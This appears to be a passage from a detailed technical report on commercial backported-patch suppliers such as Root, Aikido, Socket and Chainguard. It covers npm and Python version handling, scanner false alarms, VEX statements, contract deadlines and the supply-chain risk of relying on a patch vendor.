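A better test would use new flaws. An outside group could draw 200 at random from those that npm, PyPI and Maven projects fix over a few months. For each flaw, it would choose an older version that many people still use and for which upstream has released no backport, including some versions two or more major releases behind. It would then request a patch from Root as an ordinary customer and record four results:

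- the share of all 200 requests for which Root delivered a patch
- the time from upstream's fix to a build that customers could install
- the share of delivered patches that stopped several attacks Root had not seen and passed the package's own tests
- the share that experienced engineers judged complete after reading the code

The group should count refusals and missed deadlines in the first result, so that Root cannot improve its score by declining difficult packages. It should also report new patches separately from reused ones.

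A test of 200 requests would measure a 95% delivery rate to within about three percentage points, which is enough to check Riopel's figure. Amaral's 99.9% would require about 3,000 patches without a single failure to support it. If only 200 patches were tested and all were correct, the true failure rate could be as high as 1.5%.

Lbath and colleagues report that an outside security firm confirmed 96% of the vulnerabilities found by Aikido Attack, the company's AI agent for testing customers' systems. A similar check of Aikido Libraries would take more work, because one successful attack is enough to confirm a flaw, while confirming a repair means trying many attacks that should all fail.

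## Installing a patched package and getting scanners to recognise it

Installing a patched build of Bootstrap means changing a few lines in the bakery's project. Keeping the build installed is harder, and so is getting a scanner to stop reporting the fixed flaw when the package still has an old version number.

### Installing the patched Bootstrap

The programmer can first check whether Root has a patch by using its free command-line tool, the Root Patcher. The tool compares a project's lockfile with Root's catalogue and previews the changes. Anyone can run the preview without an account, but downloading the patched packages requires a subscription.

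Root's *JavaScript*, a setup guide, covers npm and similar tools. For Bootstrap, the steps are:

1. Connect the project to Root's registry, the server that holds the patched packages. The programmer adds its address and an access token to the project's npm settings, and keeps the token out of the source code. npm then asks Root for every package, and Root passes on requests for packages it has not patched to the public registry.
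2. Replace the Bootstrap entry in package.json, the file that lists the site's direct dependencies.
3. Add the same replacement under "overrides". This also changes any copy of Bootstrap that another package brings in. A patch for a purely transitive dependency, such as date-reader, needs only the override.
4. Run npm's install command. If package.json and the lockfile disagree, npm follows package.json and updates the lockfile. The programmer saves both files with the project.
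5. Run the site's tests and look at the pages that use Bootstrap most.
6. Build and deploy the site with the command "npm ci", which requires the two files to agree and leaves package.json alone.
7. Check that the live site uses the new copy.

After the second and third steps, package.json contains these lines:

```json
"dependencies": {
  "bootstrap": "npm:@rootio/bootstrap@3.4.1-root.io.1"
},
"overrides": {
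  "bootstrap": "npm:@rootio/bootstrap@3.4.1-root.io.1"
}
```

The site's code still refers to "bootstrap", but npm installs @rootio/bootstrap. Root uses its own name because it cannot publish under the original one on npm's public registry. The two entries must match exactly or npm will not install the package. Root promises customers that "the version string stays the same", and its setup example shows a version number without a suffix. But the Bootstrap build has a suffix, so the programmer should copy the full version number from Root's catalogue.

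The lockfile also stores a fingerprint of each package, which npm checks at every installation. Root tells customers to expect this check to fail because a patched package has different contents. That explanation is reasonable if the lockfile still has the old fingerprint. Once npm has recorded the new one, another failure means the package has changed again, and the programmer should find out why before continuing. Turning the check off is unsafe because it also catches tampering.

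An upgrade can pass its tests while the vulnerable copy is still in place. Shopify, which provides software for online shops, uses an AI agent to follow each security upgrade through to completion. In one case, two upgrades passed their tests, but engineers had merged only one into the main code, so the other vulnerable package remained. The bakery's programmer should also check the live site. Bootstrap runs in visitors' browsers, so the programmer can open the site and inspect the Bootstrap file it loads. Many sites load Bootstrap from a public file server. If the bakery's site does, installing the patched package won't change the file visitors receive.

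A company with many projects can avoid editing each one by using Aikido's *Registry Proxy*. The company's private registry then fetches packages through Aikido, which blocks malware and very new releases and supplies patched versions where it has them. The proxy supports only npm and Python packages. JFrog's *Zero-Touch Remediation Overview* describes a similar service, which rewrites npm lockfiles before installation. If JFrog's service has no suitable patch, it supplies the original package, so a successful installation does not mean that every package is safe.

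### Installing a patched container image

For a container image, the programmer adds Root's registry address before the base image's name (for example, python:3.12-slim) in the build instructions, then rebuilds, tests and redeploys the site. This needs no overrides, but Root's *Service Level Agreement* (2025) does not cover anything the customer adds on top of the base image.

The label "3.12-slim" stays the same when Root publishes a new build, so it does not show which build is running. The programmer should compare the running image's digest, a fingerprint of its contents, with the digest of the copy that passed the tests.

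### Why npm ranks the patched build below the original

Under semantic versioning, a hyphen after the version number marks a pre-release, an early copy for testing. Pre-releases rank below the finished version, so npm puts the Bootstrap versions in this order, from lowest to highest:

3.4.0, 3.4.1-aikido.1, 3.4.1-root.io.1, 3.4.1, 4.0.0

Aikido's build sorts before Root's only because of alphabetical order. The range ^3.4.1 covers versions from 3.4.1 up to but not including 4.0.0, so it excludes both patched builds, which rank below 3.4.1. The range ^3.4.0 also excludes them because npm ignores pre-releases unless the range itself includes a pre-release of the same version. The override avoids this problem by replacing Bootstrap regardless of the range another package specifies.

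A more dangerous mistake is to write ^3.4.1-aikido.1. That range accepts the patched build, but it also accepts the vulnerable official 3.4.1, which ranks higher. If the registry offers both, npm will pick the official one the next time it chooses a version. npm adds the caret by default when programmers install a package by name, so they need to use the option that saves an exact version.

Semantic versioning also allows a label after a plus sign, but npm ignores that label when it compares versions, so it would treat 3.4.1+root.io.1 and 3.4.1 as the same version. Python does distinguish them. Root (2026) lists 1.9.4+root.io.1 as a patched build of mcp, a Python package for connecting AI models to other software. Python ranks this build just above 1.9.4, and a project that requires exactly 1.9.4 will accept it.

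Root's names and version numbers for Python packages are inconsistent, though. The same record calls the package rootio-mcp, which pip, Python's installer, treats as a different package. The example in Root's *Library Catalog*, 2.31.0.root.io.3, has a full stop in place of the plus sign, so it is not a valid Python version number. Customers should test the exact name and number before changing a large project.

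Maven ranks a version with an unfamiliar suffix above the plain version, but ranks one with a suffix such as "alpha", "beta" or "snapshot" below it. This order matters less in Maven, which normally uses the version declared closest to the application, even if another is higher. The package name matters more, because the Root Patcher changes part of it for Java packages. Maven then treats the patched and original copies as unrelated packages and could load both. To prevent this, the tool adds exclusions that stop other dependencies from bringing the original back.

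| Package system | Form of the patched version | Rank against the original | How the project gets the patched build |
|---|---|---|---|
| npm | 3.4.1-root.io.1 | Lower | An override |
| Python | 1.9.4+root.io.1 | Higher | pip prefers it if both copies have the same name |
| Maven | 1.2.0-root.io.1 (illustrative) | Higher | A changed declaration, plus exclusions |
| Go | v0.17.0-rootio.1 | Lower | A "replace" line in the project's settings |
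| Debian and Ubuntu | The original number followed by .root.io.1 | Higher | The system's package manager |

### Why scanners report flaws that are gone

Most scanners compare package names and version numbers, not the code itself. Because a backport keeps the old version number, a scanner may still report the fixed flaw.

*Vulnerability Scanning* from Trivy, a free scanner, gives the example of requests, a package that Python programs use to fetch web pages. Upstream fixed CVE-2023-32681 in version 2.31.0, while Red Hat backported the fix to its own copy of 2.20.0. A scanner that had only upstream's data would wrongly flag Red Hat's copy as vulnerable. Trivy avoids this error by using Red Hat's data for packages that came from Red Hat.

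The pre-release suffix causes further errors in npm. This table shows what a scanner would conclude if it recognised @rootio/bootstrap as Bootstrap and compared the numbers literally:

| Affected versions in the database | Official 3.4.1 | 3.4.1-root.io.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything below 4.0.0 | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| From 3.4.1 up to, but not including, 4.0.0 | Vulnerable | Safe |
| Everything below 3.4.1 | Safe | Vulnerable |

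If the affected versions start at 3.4.1, the scanner clears Root's build only because it ranks below 3.4.1, and would do so even if Root had fixed nothing. The opposite error can happen with CVE-2019-8331, which Bootstrap's maintainers fixed in 3.4.1. A scanner could clear the official release but flag Root's copy of the same code. Root (2026) has its own record for this CVE, perhaps to prevent that false alarm, though the record may also cover older releases.

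Renaming a package can hide real flaws from scanners. Public databases list Bootstrap's flaws under "bootstrap", so a scanner that searches for @rootio/bootstrap may miss them all, including those Root has not patched. Aikido's build keeps the original name, which makes this less likely but brings back the false alarms.

### Which scanners use Root's data

A scanner can avoid these errors by reading the supplier's own records. Root's *Scanner Compatibility* lists 13 scanners, including Trivy and Grype, that recognise its patches with "no configuration required". But Root's *VEX Statements* warns that Trivy, Grype and Snyk will flag CVEs Root has already patched unless customers give the scanners extra information.

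Trivy reads Root's data only for the system packages in Debian, Ubuntu and Alpine images. According to Trivy's *Root.io*, the scanner recognises patched packages by their version suffix, and the feature is experimental. Trivy uses other databases for npm, Python and Java packages, so it can recognise Root's patched GLib but not its patched Bootstrap.

It is less clear whether Grype, a free scanner from Anchore, will recognise Root's patched packages. Anchore says Grype can cancel an alert if its data includes a record that a version is unaffected. In the request *Add Root IO vulnerability data provider*, Root developer chait-slim offered code that would add such records for Root's packages. The request was still open on 28 January 2026, when an Anchore engineer reported that it had failed a test.

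Root's data had removed three alerts from each of two test images, and nobody had yet labelled those alerts as false. The packages also surprised the engineer because they had ordinary Ubuntu version numbers and did not look like Root's. If the data silenced alerts for packages that Root had not repaired, that would be worse than a false alarm.

Amaral (August 2025) wrote in *When Scanners Fail* that Aikido also read Root's data directly and that Aqua, Sysdig, OX, Orca and Jit received it through Trivy. These five probably have the same gap in their coverage of application packages. By Amaral's account, most other well-known scanners did not use the data, but Root has since added several of them to its list, including Wiz, Qualys and Datadog. A customer can test the claim by scanning a patched and an unpatched copy of the same package and checking that the scanner flags only the unpatched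 one.

### VEX statements

If a scanner lacks Root's data, the customer can give it a VEX statement, a machine-readable note on whether a CVE affects a particular product. Chainguard's *What is OpenVEX* lists four statuses: not affected, affected, fixed and under investigation. "Fixed" means somebody has repaired the flaw. "Not affected" can mean the flawed code is still there but attackers cannot reach it.

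Root supplies a VEX statement with every patched package. According to Root's *VEX Reports*, Trivy and Grype can read it during a scan, while Wiz and Orca let customers upload it. Trivy applies a statement only if the package identifier in the statement matches the one in the scan, so a statement about @rootio/bootstrap would not cancel an alert about Aikido's build of bootstrap.

Root suggests that Snyk users add a rule that ignores the CVE until 31 December 2099. This is bad advice, because the alert could stay off even if a later installation brought back the vulnerable version. A rule that expires after a month or two would make somebody check that the patched build is still in place.

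A VEX statement is a claim by the supplier, not a test result. Root says it also uses these statements to declare that any remaining known flaws in a package are not exploitable. That is a very broad promise, since whether a flaw is exploitable can depend on how the customer uses the package, so a security team should review the "not affected" statements separately from the "fixed" ones.

Root's service agreement also offers "VEX-enforced" images. If Root judges a flaw irrelevant or low-risk and the customer agrees, Root can modify the image so that scan results reflect this judgment. An auditor who sees only the clean scan might wrongly assume that someone had fixed the code.

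### Reading the OSV record for Bootstrap

Root's records in OSV are public, so anyone can check which builds it lists for a CVE. The record for CVE-2025-1647 has these main fields:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| ID | ROOT-APP-NPM-CVE-2025-1647 | Root's name for the record, which includes the CVE number |
| Published | 16 July 2026, 06:13:18 UTC | When the record appeared |
| Modified | 16 July 2026, 13:00:16 UTC | When the record last changed |
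| Severity | Medium | Root's severity label for the flaw |
| Ecosystem | Root:npm | A category for Root's builds, separate from ordinary npm packages |
| Package | @rootio/bootstrap; bootstrap | The names of Root's and Aikido's builds |
| Introduced | 0 | Root treats every earlier version as affected |
| Fixed | 3.4.1-root.io.1; 3.4.1-aikido.1 | The builds that contain the fix |
| upstream_version | 3.4.1-root.io.1; 3.4.1-aikido.1 | Despite the name, these are not Bootstrap's own version numbers |

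The separate ecosystem matters because the official 3.4.1 ranks above both "fixed" builds. A program that applied this record to ordinary npm packages would conclude that the vulnerable release was safe.

Longer lists are even easier to misread. For CVE-2026-2229 in undici, a JavaScript package for web requests, Root (2026) lists 18 fixed builds of four releases. Under OSV's rules, a program would treat every version above the lowest build as fixed, including 6.21.3-root.io.1, which is not on the list. It is safer to check that the list includes the exact installed version.

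A record's publication date doesn't show when Root first made the patch. Root published the records for three Bootstrap CVEs, with IDs from 2019, 2024 and 2025, in the same second, so it probably uploaded them together. Root began offering records in this format only in December 2025, so records for earlier patches are dated after the patches were made.

If Root lists only finished builds, the dates can still show that a build existed by a certain time. Root (2026) last changed its record for merge, a small JavaScript package, on 18 June 2026. That record includes version 1.2.1-aikido.2, so Root was using Aikido's name in its version numbers 12 days before Aikido announced the purchase.

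A higher revision number means only that Root built the package again. Root lists two revisions of merge 1.2.1 as fixing the same CVE. The second could correct a fault in the first, fix another flaw or change only the packaging. The undici record suggests that revisions often add fixes, so a high number is not a sign of bad patches. For version 6.21.3, the record lists revisions 2 to 7 but not revision 1, which Root probably made for an earlier flaw.

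A CVE record does not prove that there was a flaw to fix, so a supplier's total of patched CVEs can include some that were not vulnerabilities. For example, Root (2026) lists CVE-2022-23529 in jsonwebtoken, a package for handling login tokens, as a high-severity vulnerability it has patched. The organisation that issued this CVE number had already withdrawn it because the reported problem was not a vulnerability.

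### What commonly goes wrong

The vulnerable version can come back by accident, for example if a programmer deletes an override that looks unnecessary or merges an old copy of the lockfile. Shopify's agent found that reusing old lockfiles in one batch of upgrades would have undone two unrelated upgrades.

On Debian, the next official update to GLib would normally rank above Root's patched copy. If that update fixed only a different flaw, the usual upgrade command would install it and lose Root's patch. The Root Patcher replaces Python packages that are already installed, so a fresh build from an unchanged requirements list could fetch the originals again.

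The team can guard against this by checking the installed versions at every build and stopping the build if a patched version is no longer there. The Root Patcher's preview can do part of this check, since it can fail a build when Root has a patch that the project lacks. It will not detect flaws for which Root has no patch.

If Root's registry is unreachable, the bakery's site keeps running, but the programmer may not be able to build a new version. Root aims for 99.9% availability, which allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. Planned maintenance and outages at cloud providers do not count towards that limit, and customers get no automatic refund if Root misses the target. An expired access token can also stop an installation.

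With Python, an outage can be harder to notice. Root tells pip users to add the public registry as a second source. If pip cannot reach Root, it may install the official, vulnerable package from the public registry. If a project specifies the full patched version, such as 1.9.4+root.io.1, the installation will fail instead, which is safer. A company can also keep copies of its patched packages in a private registry, which would be useful if it later left the supplier.

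An auditor may reject the evidence, particularly if a different scanner still shows open CVEs. Root recommends giving auditors the VEX statement and a list of the software's components. Both come from the supplier, so the team should add the diff, the exploit results before and after the patch, and proof of which version the live site uses. Some auditors may accept only official releases, so the bakery should ask before it subscribes and have the auditor scan one patched package with their own tool. A sound patch will protect the site even if the auditor still refuses it, but the bakery will then need a formal exception or an upgrade to a newer Bootstrap.

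## Comparing suppliers of patched packages

Aikido is one of several companies that sell repaired open-source packages. Like Aikido with Root, Socket patches the version a customer already uses. Chainguard rebuilds packages from source and adds backports to some. TuxCare and HeroDevs maintain old versions that upstream maintainers have abandoned. Linux distributions such as Debian provide free fixes for the system packages they publish.

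### Coverage

Root offers patched packages for JavaScript, Python, Java, Go, .NET and PHP. It claims to support "any version", and says suppliers that rebuild from source support only maintained ones. Under Root's service agreement, however, customers may have to pay extra for "Extended Life Support" if upstream has abandoned their version or it has many CVEs.

Socket's patching tool handles JavaScript and Python by default, and users can add Rust, Go, Java, PHP and .NET, though support for a language doesn't mean Socket has many patches for it. Socket also says it patches abandoned packages that upstream will never fix. This is more ambitious than Root's usual practice of waiting for an upstream fix. It is also riskier because nobody upstream has already worked out the repair.

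Chainguard's main product protects against malware by rebuilding Java, JavaScript and Python packages from upstream's source code, which keeps out anything an attacker adds after the source is written. This would have helped against the malicious axios releases, which Chainguard counts among such attacks. It may not help when an attacker controls the source itself, as the keyv attacker appears to have done. Rebuilding also leaves upstream's ordinary flaws in place.

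Chainguard sells backports as an additional feature, for selected libraries and only for high and critical flaws. Chainguard's *Learning Lab* (2026) gives the example of CVE-2026-22731 in Spring Boot, a Java framework for web services. Upstream fixed the flaw in version 4.0.3, and Chainguard planned to backport the fix to the 3.5 and 3.4 series, then to others on request. It is unclear how far back Chainguard will go. It promises security fixes for six months after upstream stops supporting a version, but parts of that policy seem to concern versions of the programming language, not of the library.

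Aikido was already selling backports through a partnership with TuxCare before it bought Root. In *Securing Legacy Dependencies with Aikido and TuxCare*, Aikido's Madeline Lawrence gives the example of SnakeYAML, a Java package that reads settings files. Teams on the abandoned version 1 can install 1.33.tuxcare.1 instead of moving to version 2. The service began with Java, and Aikido's *AutoFix for Open Source Deps* now lists 143 packages in five languages, including 57 for JavaScript and 48 for Java.

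That list includes Bootstrap, Next.js, undici and jsonwebtoken, all of which Root also patches. TuxCare and Root make their patches separately, so a buyer should ask whose build Aikido will propose and whether Aikido plans to keep both.

HeroDevs supports whole products that their maintainers have dropped, such as Next.js 12. Debian supports each release for about five years, but covers only the packages it publishes itself.

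Root rates the bakery's Bootstrap flaw, CVE-2025-1647, as medium, so Chainguard's backports would not cover it, and neither would Socket's free patches, which are for critical flaws. Root and Aikido list patched builds. TuxCare supports Bootstrap, but the bakery would have to confirm that TuxCare's build fixes this CVE. Debian publishes its own copy of Bootstrap 3, but updating that copy does not patch the one npm installed.

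The table compares what the suppliers offer for application packages, except in the Debian column. Aikido publishes little about how TuxCare reviews and signs its work, so several of those entries are questions for a buyer to ask.

| | Aikido with Root | Socket | Chainguard Libraries | TuxCare, through Aikido | Debian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Languages | JavaScript, Python, Java, Go, .NET, PHP | Mainly JavaScript and Python | JavaScript, Python, Java | JavaScript, Python, Java, PHP, .NET | Debian's own packages |
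| Old versions | Yes, sometimes at extra cost | Yes, including abandoned packages | Selected libraries, high and critical flaws | 143 listed packages | About five years per release |
| Repair deadline | 7 to 60 days, with large exceptions | None advertised | None | Ask | None |
| Who reviews patches | AI agents and staff | An engineer | Two engineers | Ask | Debian's maintainers |
| Can the buyer read the change? | Yes, after logging in | Yes, before installing | Ask for the diff | Ask | Yes, publicly |
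| Proof of origin | Signed build record | Fingerprints of the changed files | Signed build record | Ask | Signed package lists |
| Price | $3,950 a year per container image; ask about libraries | Free for critical flaws | Ask | Ask | Free |
| Usable after the contract | Probably the installed copies | All patches | Packages already delivered | Ask | Everything |

The entries on review are the suppliers' own claims. Root's price comes from its listing on AWS Marketplace, Amazon's shop for business software, and includes only basic support. At that rate, a customer with six images, like BigID, would pay $23,700 a year.

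### Repair deadlines

Root has published several different deadlines. These come from Root's service agreement, Root's *Vulnerability statuses* and the AWS listing:

| Source | Critical | High | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service agreement, standard plan for images | 30 days | 30 days | 60 days |
| Service agreement, enhanced plan for images | 7 days | 14 days | 30 days |
| Online documentation, images and packages | 7 days | 14 days | 60 days |
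| AWS listing, Enterprise plan | 7 days | 7 days | Not listed |

The service agreement sets no deadlines for libraries. A customer who wants a seven-day limit for npm packages should have it written into the order form, which overrides the agreement if Root's chief executive signs it. The cheapest plan on AWS offers only "reasonable-effort remediation".

For libraries, the agreement also covers only CVEs discovered after the subscription starts, which excludes the flaws that most customers want to fix first. It wouldn't cover any of the 46 flaws for which the ordering service needed backports. The team could install any patches Root already had for these flaws on the first day. For the rest, the team might need to buy "CVE Burn Down Credits", and Root would have no deadline unless the order form set one.

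For new flaws, Root's deadline runs from when it can find a possible fix. This can be an upstream release, another distribution's patch, or a proposed change that upstream has not accepted, as long as somebody has validated it. If Root can't find one and the risk is high or critical, customers can ask a team called Root Labs to try to write a fix. That partly resolves the contradiction in Root's documents about flaws without an official fix, but Root promises only reasonable efforts, and the work may take 30 days.

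For images, a high or critical flaw in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities has a shorter deadline of 72 hours, or 48 hours on the enhanced plan. The shorter deadline helps only if CISA adds the flaw quickly, which it did not do for OpenEMR.

Root's deadlines become "advisory targets" during a surge, when serious CVEs in a library arrive at more than 2.5 times their monthly average for the past year. That threshold is very low for most libraries. A library with four serious CVEs in a year averages one every three months, so a month with a single new one would be at three times the average. Root may not intend to apply the clause this way, but a buyer should ask for a minimum number of CVEs before the clause takes effect.

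Root faces few penalties for missing a deadline under the standard agreement. Customers get no automatic credits, although Root promises credits on the Enterprise plan in its AWS listing. To end the contract over a missed deadline, a customer must wait until Root has taken twice the allowed time, go through Root Labs, give written notice and allow another 45 days. For a critical flaw on the standard image plan, this takes at least 105 days. Root can also prevent termination by offering a reasonable alternative, such as a workaround or an image that includes a notice to scanners that the flaw is not a risk.

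Chainguard (2026) sets faster deadlines for its container images. It aims to patch flaws in CISA's catalogue within one day, other critical flaws within seven days and the rest within 14, counted from the day a suitable fix is public. It promises "commercially reasonable efforts" to meet these targets, and it can count a CVE as patched once it has added the CVE to its advisory feed. For libraries, it promises reasonable efforts but sets no deadline.

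The difference between a seven-day and a 30-day deadline matters most for flaws that attackers start using within a month of publication. Even then, a fast supplier cannot protect a customer who takes a month to install the patch.

### Testing the "locked-down" claim

Aikido presented Root as an alternative to suppliers that require customers to adopt "locked-down" replacements. SiliconANGLE summarised the objection to those replacements as swapping one dependency for another.

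The claim is fairest for container images. Chainguard builds its images on its own version of Linux, so a team switching from Debian has to check that everything still works. Root patches the Debian image the team already has.

It is much weaker for application packages. Chainguard's patched JavaScript packages keep the old version number and add a short suffix, as Root's do, and npm installs them normally. Chainguard's *Master Service and License Agreement* (2026) allows customers to modify the packages and, after the contract ends, to continue using any they have already received. They would lose access to Chainguard's registry, so would need to keep their own copies.

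Chainguard bars customers from including its products in their own products in a way that lets outsiders reverse-engineer them. This is awkward for websites, because anyone can read the JavaScript that a website sends to a browser. The agreement also preserves customers' rights under the original open-source licences, which probably resolves the problem for a package like Bootstrap, but a company that sends patched code to its users should ask Chainguard to confirm this.

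The claim is wrong for Socket. Customers can copy its patched packages into their own code repository, so that builds don't depend on Socket, or install them from links that Socket says are permanent. Socket promises that customers can keep the patches "even if you cancel Socket or we disappear". The links would stop working if Socket's servers did, so copying the packages is safer. Socket's tool can also apply saved patches offline and restore the original files.

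HeroDevs fits Delbare's description better. Its *Terms of Service* describe its additions to abandoned software as "proprietary fixes or patches". Before signing, customers should find out whether they may keep using the patches after they stop paying.

Aikido is less clear than Socket or Chainguard about whether customers can keep using patched packages after their subscription ends. Root's *Terms of Service* (2025) allow customers to use its packages "during the subscription term", but also state that the packages keep their original open-source licences. Those licences normally have no end date, so the bakery could probably continue to run its patched Bootstrap. However, it would have no right to download the package again, so its next clean installation could fail if it had not saved a copy.

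Under Root's terms, customers may keep its diffs permanently for "internal compliance, audit, and security purposes". Reapplying a patch to their own software sounds like a security purpose, but customers should get Aikido to confirm this in writing. Root wrote these terms before the purchase, so customers should also ask whether Root's terms or Aikido's apply.

Root also exaggerates how independent its customers are when it compares itself with its rivals. It says that only the rivals require "registry migration", but Root's customers have to log in to its registry to download patched libraries. And a project that replaces bootstrap with @rootio/bootstrap then depends on Root's package instead of the original.

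Customers of any supplier can keep an old patched build forever, but without a subscription nobody will update it when the next flaw appears. They can reduce this dependence by learning to maintain patches themselves. *Patching and forking in package managers* (2026) describes free tools that store a diff alongside a project and apply it at each installation. Such tools exist for JavaScript, PHP and Rust, but patching is harder for Java teams because Maven has retired its official patching plugin.

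### The supplier as a target

Customers install a supplier's packages on the servers that run their businesses. An attacker who took over Root's publishing system could add malware to a new build of Bootstrap and send it to every customer who updated. Many customers would install it quickly because they would expect it to fix a vulnerability.

Attackers have already used security companies this way. In September 2025, a worm infected at least 187 npm packages, briefly including several from CrowdStrike, according to Krebs on Security. In a later campaign, attackers put self-spreading malware into several of the channels Checkmarx uses to distribute its tools, including container images and add-ons for a code editor, according to Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks.

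Root's AWS listing mentions a third case, the compromise of the scanner Trivy in March 2026, and says Root's images stayed clean because Root builds from source. But Trivy's users were trusting a security tool, as Root's customers do, so the incident is equally a warning about relying on Root. Lev Pachmanov of Seal Security, which also sells patched packages, acknowledges this risk on SecuritySenses' *Seal Security* page: "A compromise on our end is a compromise on theirs."

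Signatures protect against some of these attacks. The supplier signs each package with a secret key, and the customer uses a matching public key to check that nobody has changed the package since. A signed build record, or provenance attestation, also identifies the source code and build system used to produce the package. Chainguard and Root both claim to meet Level 3 of SLSA, a public standard for such records. At that level, the build system must isolate jobs from each other and from the signing key, so that a compromised job cannot forge a record for another.

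Chainguard signs its JavaScript packages through Sigstore, a public signing service, so customers can check where a package came from without relying on Chainguard's own software. Socket's tool records a fingerprint of each file before and after patching. This will reveal later changes to the file, but not malware that an attacker put in the patch before Socket recorded the fingerprint.

None of these checks proves that a patch is correct. If Root's agents misdiagnose a flaw, or an attacker gets a malicious change through Root's review, Root's build system will still sign the result.

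### Relying on one company's judgement

A supplier makes many decisions that customers would otherwise make themselves. It decides whether an old version contains a flaw, which upstream changes belong to the fix and when the patch is good enough. Chainguard also assigns the severity scores that determine its deadlines for images. A supplier's mistake can affect every customer with the same package at once.

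Aikido has an additional conflict of interest because it sells both the scanner and the patch. Its scanner reports a flaw, Aikido proposes its own patched build, and the scanner then reports that the flaw is gone. This arrangement is convenient, and abusing it would damage Aikido's business. But an honest error in Aikido's data could hide a flaw at every step, so customers should also use another company's scanner.

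The contracts leave most of the risk with the customer. Root advertises "Zero Breaking Changes" but provides its services "as is" and does not promise that they are free of errors. Chainguard advertises packages that work the same as the upstream versions but warns in its CVE policy that modified libraries may behave differently. Root normally limits its liability to the fees a customer owed for the previous 12 months. A customer with one image at the list price could recover at most $3,950, unless Root was grossly negligent or another exception applied.

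### Safeguards

A team can limit the damage from a compromised or mistaken supplier without giving up the patches:

- **Approve exact builds.** Pin the full version number and fingerprint, so a new build cannot enter the application until somebody accepts it.
- **Check signatures automatically.** Stop the build if the signature or build record is missing or names the wrong supplier. Chainguard provides a command for this.
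- **Read the diff.** A backport should be short. A new dependency, a script that runs during installation, or a change to unrelated files needs an explanation. If the supplier provides no diff, compare the package with the official release.
- **Use the supplier only where necessary.** npm can fetch packages whose names begin with @rootio from Root and everything else from the public registry. An attack on Root's registry would then threaten only the patched packages.
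- **Keep private copies.** Store every approved build and its diff in the company's own registry.
- **Plan a retreat.** For each patched package, record which official version to return to and how to block the original flaw in the meantime.

Reading diffs takes the most time. The ordering service would have up to 46 to read at first, then a few a month. A team that cannot spare someone to read them all should at least read the patches for packages that handle logins, payments or files from strangers.

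### Which supplier suits which team

For flaws in an image's system packages, a team should start with the distribution's free updates. It needs a paid supplier only if the distribution has left serious flaws unfixed, or if the team cannot upgrade from a release that the distribution no longer supports.

A team with one or two flaws in JavaScript or Python packages should check Socket's free patches first. If Socket has none and the fix is only a few lines, a programmer who knows the package can probably maintain the patch for less than a subscription costs. Socket also suits a company that must be able to rebuild its software without an outside service.

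TuxCare and HeroDevs suit companies that depend on a large abandoned product, such as an old version of Spring or Next.js, and need years to replace it. The buyer can check that the supplier covers that product and ask for the supplier's record of past fixes. A broad catalogue adds little for a company with only one old framework.

Chainguard Libraries best suits a team that upgrades regularly and worries mainly about malware in new releases. Its backports are a useful extra for serious flaws, but they could leave many packages uncovered at a company several major versions behind.

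Aikido with Root best suits a team like the ordering service's, which has old versions of many packages and can upgrade only a few at a time. Teams that already use Aikido's scanner will find it easier to adopt. Before signing, the ordering team should look up its 15 packages in Root's catalogue, which lists the CVEs fixed in each version. If Root has patched 12 of them, the team can test those builds immediately and has only three migrations to start with. If Root has patched four, the team should get a price and a date for the other 11, because the standard agreement promises neither.

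## Sending fixes back to open-source projects

A patched build protects only the supplier's customers. If the original project accepts the same fix and releases it, everyone who uses the package can install it for free. According to SiliconANGLE, when Aikido bought Root, it promised to backport fixes for critical, actively exploited flaws in the package systems it supports and contribute them to the projects that maintain the code.

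### What the promise leaves out

The promise covers only flaws that are critical and that attackers are already using. manda.be left out the word "critical", which makes the promise sound broader than it is.

Most of Root's patched builds probably fall outside Aikido's promise to offer fixes, because it covers only critical flaws. Root rates the bakery's Bootstrap flaw as medium, so the promise does not cover that fix. OSV's *ROOT-APP-PYPI-CVE-2025-69227* (2026) lists seven patched builds of two old releases of aiohttp, a Python package for web requests, but Root rates that flaw as high, so the promise does not cover those builds either. For the ordering service, the promise would cover only the critical flaws among the six under attack.

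The boundary is also vague. VulnCheck lists far more flaws as exploited than CISA does, so the choice of catalogue matters a lot. Severity ratings also depend on who assigns them. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) examined flaws that the AI company Anthropic had found with its model Claude. Claude rated 91.5% of them critical or high, while the projects' maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Reports of Aikido's promise don't specify whose ratings it will use, a deadline, or a minimum number of fixes.

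Riopel called the decision "a choice between walled gardens and real support for open source", according to The Next Web. That description is generous for a promise with two narrow conditions, especially since Root shows its diffs only to people who log in.

Adrian Estrada also welcomed the promise. Estrada is chief technology officer of NodeSource, which supports users of Node.js, and sits on the board of the OpenJS Foundation, which hosts many JavaScript projects. When Aikido announced the programme, Estrada said maintainers were "drowning in security work" and predicted that the backports would reduce their workload.

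### The record since June

As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that Aikido had kept the promise: no list of contributed fixes, no merged change credited to the programme, and no statement from a maintainer who had received a fix.

Aikido may still have contributed fixes that are hard to trace to the company, because programmers usually submit changes from personal accounts and maintainers rarely announce who sent them a patch. Secrecy is a weaker explanation for the lack of visible contributions. A flaw that has a CVE number and is being used by attackers is already known, so Aikido could normally submit the fix openly.

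Aikido could answer most doubts about its promise by publishing a record of its fixes, which is not difficult. The security firm Trail of Bits runs a public scoreboard, much longer than Aikido would need, for an AI-assisted effort covering 70 open-source codebases. It shows 2,036 reports of possible bugs: 466 have a fix merged upstream, 213 have a fix waiting for a decision, and 1,357 have no submitted fix. It also links to individual fixes.

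### From a patch to an official release

Suppose attackers start freezing shops' servers with long dates, and Aikido has a backport for date-reader 1.4. Several things have to happen before other users benefit:

1. Aikido decides whether it can discuss the fix in public. If its agents have found a new route to the flaw, it should tell the maintainers privately first.
2. Aikido submits the change to the project's code for version 1, with a test and an explanation of how the backport differs from the fix in version 2.
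3. A maintainer reads the change, runs the tests and asks for corrections.
4. Someone with the right to publish date-reader releases version 1.4.1 on npm. Merging the change is not enough, since users install packages from npm and not from the project's working files.
5. The maintainers add 1.4.1 to the public list of fixed versions, so that scanners stop reporting it.

Aikido controls only the first two steps. Some projects also restrict AI-written contributions, which could rule out Root's patches however good they are.

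The fourth step is often impossible for the versions Root specialises in. Bootstrap 3, for example, no longer gets official releases, so even a perfect backport could not be included in one. Aikido could publish the patch itself, but users would have to find it, trust it and apply it without help from the project's maintainers.

At the other extreme, maintainers who still support an old series often write the backport themselves, as the Next.js team did for version 12. Aikido's contributions would therefore be most useful to projects whose maintainers would accept a fix for an old version but don't have time to write one.

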